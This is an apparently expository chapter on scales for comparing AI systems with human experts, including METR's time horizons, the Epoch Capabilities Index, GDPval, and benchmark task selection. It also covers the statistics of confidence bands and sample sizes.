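A well-chosen expert gives a fair reference for each task, but a bug fix, a chemistry question and a legal brief are still scored in different units. Researchers have tried several ways to put them on one scale. METR, the organisation behind RE-Bench, describes tasks by how long they take a human expert. Epoch AI combines each AI system's results on many benchmarks into one estimated ability score, and other researchers have tried to place people on that scale. OpenAI asks professionals whether they prefer an AI system's work or an expert's. These methods all lose information that a performance profile keeps, but they make it easier to follow progress over several years.

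### METR's time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that researchers estimate it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

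METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. METR then runs each AI system several times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls as tasks get longer:

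p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p(t) is the estimated chance of success on a task that takes an expert t hours, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an AI system succeeds in 80% of attempts at 1-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its ratio of successes to failures is 4 on the short tasks and 1/4 on the long ones. The ratio falls by a factor of 16 as the length rises by a factor of 16, so β is 1. The ratio reaches 1 at 4 hours, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 4 × 1/4, or 1 hour, and the 99% horizon is 4 × 1/99, or about 2.4 minutes. Real results never fit a curve this neatly, so METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely.

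Two systems with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. If β were 0.5 instead of 1, the 50% horizon could still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would be only 15 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

In the invented five-task example, the AI system solves the tasks that take the expert 1, 2, 4 and 4 hours, and fails the 5-hour one. The best-fitting curve is a vertical drop, and any horizon between 4 and 5 hours fits equally well. The horizon would be the same whether the system took one minute or seven hours on each solved task. A performance profile would look very different in those two cases because it is based on the AI system's own times.

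The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed on some tasks of that length and always fail on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A client who knew which tasks were in which group could use GPT-5 much more effectively than the horizon suggests.

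### Where the human times come from

METR excludes failed human attempts when it estimates a task's length, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose one expert finishes a task in 2 hours, another finishes in 8 and a third gives up. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 4 hours. If the third expert would have needed 16 hours, the mean of all three would be 6.3 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened AI systems' time horizons by 28 to 47%.

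The horizon also leaves out how often the experts succeed. If half of the experts fail a 6-hour task, an AI system that solves it half the time does as well as they do, but METR's scale records only a 50% success rate at 6 hours. An expert-relative profile can show the experts' failures if the testers record them.

Many task lengths are estimates made by a METR researcher, sometimes with an expert's help, because nobody has attempted the task or nobody has succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks lack valid measured times. The problem is worst for long tasks. METR introduced version 1.1 of the test in early 2026. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of these long tasks.

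Timed human attempts and researchers' estimates both give only a rough measure of a task's length. In a March 2026 analysis of the assumptions behind its time horizons, METR estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The people METR hired also knew little about each project in advance. METR therefore compares a 2-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer, since someone familiar with the project would probably be faster.

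These errors affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task takes 1.4 times as long as METR recorded, every horizon becomes 1.4 times as long, because the curve depends only on the ratio t/h. The doubling time stays the same. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because stronger experts attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

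### How precise are the horizons?

METR's estimates have become less precise as AI systems have improved, because few tasks are hard enough to challenge the best ones. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

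METR's March analysis showed how much reasonable choices could change that figure. Some of the ranges below come from its results for recent models in general.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | About 7 to 9 hours |
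| Use a different type of curve | Down to about 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |

If Opus 4.6 had a perfect record on short tasks, its 50% time horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon would almost double, to more than 2 hours. This is because its occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one than it would without those failures.

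METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations that month, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But it considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these decisions. In version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mainly because of changes to the tasks and random variation between runs.

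The measured pace of progress depends on the period and on the tasks. Horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Since 2023, they have doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. Since 2024, they have doubled every 89 days on the new tasks. Doubling every 196 days multiplies horizons by 3.6 in a year, while doubling every 89 days multiplies them by about 17.

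In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which takes longer than 30 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) set out METR's latest position in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, writing that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

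The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some capabilities remained exponential, but models were weaker on tasks that require judgement. AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for both coding and judgement would hide this difference.

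### Is a longer task always harder for AI?

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using METR's results for 26 AI systems. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the systems' successes and failures, then compared this with the time people needed. Human time predicted difficulty well across all the tasks, but hardly at all among those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required much less improvement in AI ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

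Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and AI success to stay regular for tasks that take people days or weeks. It is already weaker in other kinds of work. They cite a METR study that found little correlation in video understanding, and a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically important tasks. A profile doesn't depend on this correlation, because it treats each task separately.

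Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI system an ability score that isn't expressed in hours. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore be a good measure of the systems' relative ability even where the number of hours is misleading.

### One ability score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) leaves out human time altogether. It gives each AI system a capability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a value, a, for how sharply it separates weak systems from strong ones. The expected score on a benchmark is

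score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

If C is 2.5 and a is 2, the system should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 2 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. A program adjusts all these values together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the published ones.

Systems that have never taken the same test can still be compared if other systems' results connect those tests. If an old system took benchmarks 1 and 2 and a new one took benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 connect benchmarks 1 and 3. Researchers can therefore extend the scale with harder benchmarks as systems reach the top of old ones.

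The drawback is that the formula gives the solver with the higher C a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever its difficulty. It can't represent an AI system that beats a person at chemistry and loses to the same person at visual puzzles. Performance profiles don't impose a fixed order, and those of the AI system and the expert cross in the invented example.

This became a practical problem when researchers added people to the scale. The capability score has no natural unit, so in 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to give it meaning in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* by treating groups of people as if they were AI models. The lab used an earlier form of Epoch AI's scale, on which GPT-5 scores 2.81 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.54.

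| Group | Capability | Examples of the human results used |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Online workers, 34.5% on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | One computer science PhD student, 40% on hard mathematics problems |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Specialists with or studying for PhDs, 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | All the FrontierMath teams combined, 35% |
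| Top performer | 4.53 | A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 90% on the same hard problems |

By this measure, leading AI models passed the average human in December 2022, the skilled generalist in February 2024 and the domain expert in May 2025. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab projected that they would pass the top performer around October 2027.

To get this order, it had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including the ARC-AGI puzzles and several tests of common sense, which are easy for most people but have historically been hard for AI systems. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain expert. The average humans had scored high on tests that were difficult for AI, while the experts had mostly taken science tests that were difficult for everyone.

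Part of that strange result came from missing data. When General-Purpose AI Policy Lab assumed that experts would get full marks on tests where average people score above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average human. But the average human's score was still too high. Filling in the gaps would help rank people against each other, but people and AI would still find different things hard.

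Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable if the aim is to measure technical and scientific knowledge, but it also removes some of the clearest evidence of where AI has lagged behind people. The claim that AI surpassed domain experts in 2025 therefore applies only to the kinds of tests that remained. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab warns that the claim doesn't mean AI can replace experts at work.

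Most of the human positions also depend on only two to four scores. The top performer's position comes from the medallist's 90% and one other person's 90% on a different benchmark. The committee's position comes from the pooled FrontierMath score, which is far above the average team's, and from a finance test on which the "score" is how often experts agreed with each other. Different data could easily change these positions and therefore the crossing dates.

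### Scales based on the world's population

Instead of a single ability score, Romero and colleagues propose a separate scale for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, such as attention, reasoning and spatial navigation. The level of a question depends on the share of the world's population, p, that would answer it correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

The base, B, sets how much rarer success becomes at each level. If B is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question. A level would then mean the same thing in every subject. An AI system could be at level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in attention, so this method keeps some of the unevenness that a single score loses.

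Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues asked AI models to estimate how such a sample would do. They gave the models each question, the share of one group that had answered it correctly, and descriptions of that group and the world's population. The questions came from five sources, including the PISA tests for 15-year-olds.

To check the method, they asked models to predict the results of everyone who took a test from the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave an average error of 6.8 points.

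The models did much worse on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science. Their predictions were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own results correlated with the true results at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments made the ranking of questions less accurate. Extending the results from test-takers to all of humanity is a bigger step than either of these, and no data exist to check it against.

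The calibration also showed that levels can be very unequal before such a correction. An AI model had first assigned levels using written guidelines that assumed a base of 10 for every ability, meaning that success becomes 10 times rarer with each level. The estimated base was about 32 for handling large volumes of material and 5.1 for knowledge, so going up three levels makes success about 33,000 times rarer on the first scale but only 133 times rarer on the second. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so questions at higher levels were hardly any harder for people.

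The top of these scales would be hard to verify even with better data. With a base of 10, only one person in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question, and few studies include enough people to measure that. The method also doesn't measure how long a person or an AI system takes. It may eventually help answer questions about human abilities in general, but it can't yet show how AI compares with experts in a particular profession.

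### Blind preference between AI and expert work

GDPval, OpenAI's blind comparison from the first section, needs no unit because judges decide only which of two pieces of work is better. Experienced professionals created tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished result for each, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Judges from the same occupation choose between that result and an AI system's, or call a tie. This works for tasks that no program can mark, and judges can consider style and judgement as well as accuracy.

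The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the AI system wins or ties. This share rose from just under half for the best model at GDPval's launch to 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI has released stronger models since.

Ties can greatly affect such figures. If an AI system wins 50 of 100 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30, it scores 70% if ties count as wins, 60% if each counts as half a win and 50% if only wins count. GPT-5.2 clearly won only about half of its comparisons, so much of its lead over the professionals came from ties. Readers need the separate shares of wins, ties and losses to know whether the AI system's work was usually better or often just as good.

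A win rate does not measure how much worse the losing report is, because a judge's choice counts the same whether that report has a clumsy paragraph or a mistake that costs the client $5,000. Two AI systems that each lose 30 of 100 comparisons have the same win rate, even if one loses only because of clumsy paragraphs and the other only because of $5,000 mistakes.

Counting wins on speed has the same weakness. If the AI system in the invented example finished task 5 in 5.1 hours instead of failing, its win rate would stay at 60%, but its performance profile would reach 1.0 instead of levelling off at 0.8.

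A win rate can also exaggerate a small advantage. If the AI system's work is always slightly better and the judges always notice, it wins 100% of the comparisons. Converting win rates to a chess-style rating doesn't help, because the rating is calculated from the same wins and losses.

Testers could recover some of the missing information by asking judges how long the weaker work would take to bring up to standard. A curve could then show the share of tasks on which the AI system's work needs at most ten minutes of repair, at most an hour, and so on. The graders in *FrontierFinance* recorded something similar by noting which financial models would be quicker to rebuild than to repair.

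### The case for a common scale

The best argument for a common scale is that researchers can't track AI progress over many years with one fixed set of tasks. GPT-2 would have scored zero on a set hard enough for 2026 models, and every current model would get full marks on a set that suited GPT-2. Profiles from two different sets of tasks can't be joined into one trend. Time horizons and the ECI can cover the whole period because they estimate how difficult tasks are relative to one another.

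A single scale can give an overall rate of progress, which separate profiles cannot, so researchers can ask whether progress is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this question for one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and describes the improvement in terms of the ECI.

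A rate of progress depends on the scale's intervals as well as its order. Progress of ten points in a year is twice as fast as five only if a point represents the same amount of improvement throughout the scale. Nguyen and Fithian's results for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes show that this condition can fail even when the overall trend looks smooth. The ECI also combines many benchmarks, so a rise in the index doesn't show which abilities have improved.

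Converting from one scale to another can make errors worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines time horizons that forecasters calculated from ECI scores. For the leading models of September 2026, this method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam compares that with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work, which imply 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models, the calculated horizons were still 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

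Naam's comparison is good evidence that hours on a benchmark don't translate directly into hours of office work. METR agrees, and has found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. But the gap doesn't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable, and 80% horizons are especially sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. The companies' internal tasks may also include vague or impossible requests, which METR tries to exclude.

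Researchers can show a trend without reducing each AI system to one number. Nguyen and Fithian's chart has a separate line for each of seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, showing how the estimated chance of success has risen with newer systems. Readers can see how fast AI is improving and on which tasks. On this chart, a system with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon differ very little at any task length, although the second horizon is almost four times as long.

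## How much depends on the choice of tasks and on chance?

A performance profile describes only the tasks in the test. The AI system in the invented example solves four tasks out of five, but this doesn't mean it has an 80% chance of solving the next task a client sends. Dolan and Moré call the height of the curve a probability, which is right for a task picked at random from the test set. For new work, the height estimates a probability only if testers picked the tasks at random from that kind of work. A law firm could do this by randomly picking 50 of the 2,000 jobs it finished last year. Most benchmark makers instead use tasks they can obtain and mark easily.

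### Near-duplicates and weights

Suppose testers add four variants of task 1 that differ only in their data. If the AI system wins those too, its win share rises from 60% to 78% (seven tasks out of nine), although it has shown no new ability. In Dolan and Moré's set of 44 problems, one problem could move a profile by at most 1/44, but four versions of the same application could together move it by 1/11 if they behaved alike.

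AI benchmarks overlap a great deal. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Three well-chosen tasks per benchmark were usually enough to rank the systems in nearly the same order as the whole benchmark (an average rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means the same order). Using so few tasks makes it cheaper to rank AI systems, but three tasks can't show how often a system succeeds. Tasks that are redundant for ranking AI systems may also still differ in how well AI does compared with people.

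A standard profile gives every task the same weight. A weighted profile replaces the count of tasks with their total weight:

ρ(τ) = (weight of tasks with r ≤ τ) / (weight of all tasks)

The weights can reflect how often a client needs each kind of task or how much it is worth. The table uses client A from the section on averages, who has 20 tasks like task 1, 10 like task 2, 5 like task 3, 1 like task 4 and 2 like task 5. It also shows the five original tasks weighted by the expert's hours, a rough measure of what a client would pay.

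| Weights | AI system's win share | AI system's solved share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 80% |
| Client A's number of tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Expert's hours | 44% | 69% |

Unequal weights make the result depend on fewer tasks. Tasks like task 1 make up 20 of client A's 38 jobs, so that one test task determines 53% of the total. Weights based on prices also go out of date. If AI becomes good at a kind of work and makes it cheap, that work loses weight.

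### Tasks chosen because AI fails them

Benchmark makers often keep only tasks that current AI systems fail, because a test that every system passes can't measure further progress. This selection makes AI look worse compared with people. In the invented example, if testers kept only the tasks that the AI system lost, tasks 4 and 5 would remain and the expert would win both.

To build a test called Harbor-Index, Shi and colleagues kept the 1,311 of their 6,627 tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. Further checks reduced these to 82. GPT-5.5 has the highest score on them, 28.0%, which is low partly because the tasks were selected to be hard for leading models. This selection may also disadvantage the three models used for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of them and GPT-5.5 wasn't, so comparing their scores may be unfair to Gemini.

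Choosing tasks because AI fails them also brings in faulty tasks. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are impossible because of a mistake, and AI solves 90% of the other 950. It then fails 145 tasks, 34% of which are faulty. In Shi and colleagues' project, human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One task required log messages in a format that was not in the instructions.

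*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) shows how much repairing tasks can change scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line. The average pass rate on 26 revised tasks rose from 37% to 49%. The pass rate rose from 5% to 80% on one task and fell from 53% to 37% on another, because the old version of the second task had accepted wrong answers.

Removing tasks once AI solves them can keep scores low for years while AI improves. Replacing a test set can have a similar effect, as it did with MIPLIB, a public library of optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of buses on a route. Its 2010 set had become too easy by the time the 2017 set was ready. A hypothetical solver with the median time of eight real ones failed to solve 17% of the 2010 problems within an hour, and about two thirds of the 2017 problems. Treating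 these results as one trend would wrongly suggest that solvers had become much worse. Testers can avoid this mistake by running the same solvers on both sets.

### How MIPLIB chooses its problems

The committee behind MIPLIB 2017 started with 5,721 problems, many of them near-copies. One group had 360 versions of the same production-planning problem. The committee treated the selection as an optimisation problem in its own right:

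1. It grouped problems that came from the same underlying model.
2. It measured 105 features of each problem, such as its size and the types of constraint. From each large group, it kept five or ten problems that differed as much as possible. This left 2,182.
3. It divided the features into 11 sets and clustered the problems separately by each set. It then looked for the largest selection that was balanced across all these clusters, with at most five problems per group and at least one from every contributor. The result was a collection of 1,065 problems.
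4. For the main test set, it considered only problems that at least one of eight solvers could solve within four hours, that took at least half of the solvers 10 seconds or more, and on which the solvers' answers agreed. It also balanced the set by each solver's speed, to avoid favouring one by accident. The final set has 240 problems.

People building an AI task set could follow most of this procedure. They could group tasks by features such as the field, the time an expert needs, the tools required and whether a program or a person marks the result. Limiting the number of tasks per group would prevent a hundred similar spreadsheet tasks from dominating the set. They could also judge difficulty from the results of several AI systems and several people, instead of keeping whichever tasks one AI system fails.

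The rule that at least one solver must succeed is harder to justify for AI, because it leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI systems can do. MIPLIB also deliberately favours hard problems. It is balanced rather than representative, because the committee chose to ignore how common each kind of problem was among the submissions. The committee warns against using average results to choose a solver for a particular application, and each of the eight solvers was the fastest on at least one submitted problem.

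### Averages across different kinds of task

An average can hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without human help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

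The average success rate can also rise when the agents haven't improved. If monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of a team's tasks and the rest were serving code, the average would rise from 36% to 57% with no change in the success rate for either kind of task. Some of the rise from 23% to 46% could have a similar cause if researchers gave agents different work in October than in March. Comparing success rates for each kind of task in both months would show how much the agents had improved.

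### An audit of three software benchmarks

Results can also change when the tasks stay the same. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf, a similar benchmark that measures speed with a project's existing tests. They ran all 740 expert solutions three times on each of four types of cloud computer.

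| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Expert's version faster than the original in all 12 runs | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Task met the benchmark's own entry rule in all 12 runs | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median variation between runs (standard deviation, percentage points) | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

SWE-Perf had the steadiest results of the three, but the experts' changes typically made almost no difference to speed, so small variations between runs could make an improvement look like a slowdown. The newer benchmark *SWE-Opt* (2026) accepts a change in speed only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

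GSO's 39 tasks look worse than they are, because requiring success in all 12 runs is strict. A task with an independent 95% chance of meeting the entry rule in each run would meet it in all 12 only 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may exclude usable tasks.

They also calculated how much individual tasks contributed to SWE-fficiency's score, which is a harmonic mean. For the eight AI agents that also appear on GSO's leaderboard, the ten worst of the 498 tasks accounted for 58.5 to 82.8% of the sum that determines the score. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task accounted for 33.6%. If the model had matched the expert on that task, its score would have risen from 0.225 to about 0.34.

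To see how much this affected the ranking, Chen and colleagues capped the penalty. Any program that took more than twice as long as the expert's counted as taking exactly twice as long. The table shows five of the eight agents.

| Model | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency rank | SWE-fficiency rank with cap | SWE-fficiency score | Score with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.155 | 0.952 |
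| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.944 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.904 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 7 | 4 | 0.102 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.157 | 0.867 |

With the cap, the top four are in the same order as on GSO, and Claude Opus 4.6 rises from about a sixth of expert performance to near parity. Chen and colleagues don't claim that this cap is the right one. A program 100 times as slow as the expert's counts the same as one twice as slow, which many users wouldn't accept.

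The scoring rule explains only part of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. The eight agents form 28 pairs, and the official rankings put 9 of these pairs in opposite orders. When Chen and colleagues scored both benchmarks by GSO's rule, 6 pairs were still in opposite orders, and those disagreements must come from the tasks or from chance.

The audit also shows how removing solved tasks could change scores. Of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that met the entry rule in every run, at least one of ten agents matched or beat the expert on 384. If the benchmarks' makers removed those, all ten agents would score zero under GSO's rule, because none matched the expert on any of the remaining 66. Yet the best AI program for each of those 66 tasks typically reached 85 to 88% of the expert's speedup.

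### Repeating runs and resampling tasks

Chance affects a comparison in two main ways. A solver may do better or worse on another attempt at the same task, and testers might have picked other tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task show how much results depend on chance. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, a benchmark of 722 small programs for agents to speed up, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) had two models attempt four tasks 20 times each under identical conditions. On one task, a model's speedup ranged from 0.51 to 100 at the usual randomness setting, while on another, results barely varied. To include this variation in a performance profile, testers can replace a task's single yes or no at each τ with the share of runs that came within τ.

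More runs on the same tasks can't show what would happen on other tasks. If results vary between tasks with standard deviation σ_task and between runs with σ_run, the standard error of an average over n tasks with k runs each is

√((σ_task² + σ_run² / k) / n)

Suppose both standard deviations are 1. With 40 tasks and one run each, the standard error is 0.22. Running each task four times lowers it to 0.18, but using the same 160 runs on 160 different tasks lowers it to 0.11.

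Testers can estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks by resampling the tasks, a method called the bootstrap. In the invented example, a program draws five tasks at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and calculates the win share. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results range from 20% to 100%, so five tasks provide very little evidence about who would win on similar work. With 50 independent tasks and the same win share of 60%, the range would be about 46% to 74%.

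If tasks come in families, the program should draw whole families. When each family has m tasks whose results have a correlation of c, n tasks are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent ones. Fifty tasks in families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 17. The range of 46 to 74% then widens to about 36 to 84%.

### Comparing two solvers

Both solvers attempt the same tasks, so testers should compare them task by task. The two totals alone don't show how uncertain a lead is. Suppose system A solves 60 of 100 tasks and system B solves 50. If A solves everything that B solves and ten more, the 95% interval for A's lead is about 4 to 16 percentage points. If A alone solves 30 tasks and B alone solves 20, the lead is still 10 points, but the interval is about −4 to 24, so B may be just as good.

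Budanaz and colleagues use such paired tests to see whether a change to an agent, such as a new tool, helps. They call a result equivalent only if the data rule out a speed difference of 1.2 times or more. Of 48 comparisons, 6 showed a significant difference in speed and 5 showed equivalence, but most were inconclusive. Ranking the agents by their averages alone would have produced a winner in nearly all 48.

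Comparing many pairs of agents also produces false alarms. Eight equally good agents form 28 pairs, so if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, one or two pairs will appear to differ on average. Budanaz and colleagues correct for this.

### Confidence bands around a profile

A profile needs an uncertainty range at every τ. Testers can get one by drawing a new profile for each resampled set of tasks and marking the middle 95% of the heights at each τ. Each range is valid for its own τ, but the true curve has more than a 5% chance of leaving the band somewhere. Agarwal and colleagues drew such bands around their Atari profiles. They resampled runs within each game, so the bands show the uncertainty from repeated runs but not from the choice of games.

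A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a band that contains the whole true curve with at least 95% probability, if the tasks are an independent random sample. The band extends above and below the measured curve by

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / (2n))

The band around a curve is ±0.61 for five tasks, ±0.30 for 20 and ±0.14 for 100. Narrowing it to ±0.05 takes 738 tasks. To compare two solvers, testers should resample the gap between their curves, because the bands around two separate curves can overlap even when the gap is clear.

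### How many tasks does a comparison need?

Budanaz and colleagues calculated that a test with 40 tasks and one run per task would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real speed difference only if the difference was about 1.3 to 2.0 times or more.

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of the speedup between identical runs. In half of the groups that Budanaz and colleagues measured, it was between 0.45 and 1.03. The smallest ratio d that a test with n tasks can reliably detect is given by

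ln d = 2.8 × √2 × σ / √n

The factor 2.8 combines a 5% false-alarm rate with an 80% chance of detection, and √2 appears because both sides of the comparison vary. With 40 tasks, d is between 1.3 and 1.9. Solving for n gives the number of tasks needed to detect other differences.

| Speed difference to detect | Tasks needed if σ = 0.45 | Tasks needed if σ = 1.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 | 35 |
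| 1.5 times | 20 | About 100 |
| 1.2 times | 96 | About 500 |
| 1.1 times | 350 | About 1,830 |

These task counts are minimums, because the formula assumes that the difference is the same on every task. In the invented example, the AI system is up to ten times as fast as the expert on some tasks and slower on others, and such variation requires many more tasks.

### Why resampling can't repair a poor task set

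Resampling can only reuse tasks already in the test. In the invented example, the expert solved all five tasks, so every resample gives a solved share of 100% and the range has no width. But someone who solves only 55% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all five.

A larger test can make a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose half of a laboratory's work is monitoring training runs and half is writing serving code, and agents succeed at each at the rate OpenAI estimated. Their true average success rate is then 52%. A test of 1,000 tasks that covered only monitoring would give 79%, with a 95% interval of about 76.5 to 81.5%.

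If the test included some tasks of both kinds, testers could correct the average by weighting each kind. They can't do this for work that is missing from the test, but they can calculate the best and worst cases. If an AI system solves 80% of the tested kinds of work, and these make up 70% of a client's jobs, it will solve between 56% of all the client's jobs (if it fails all of the remaining 30%) and 86% (if it solves them all).
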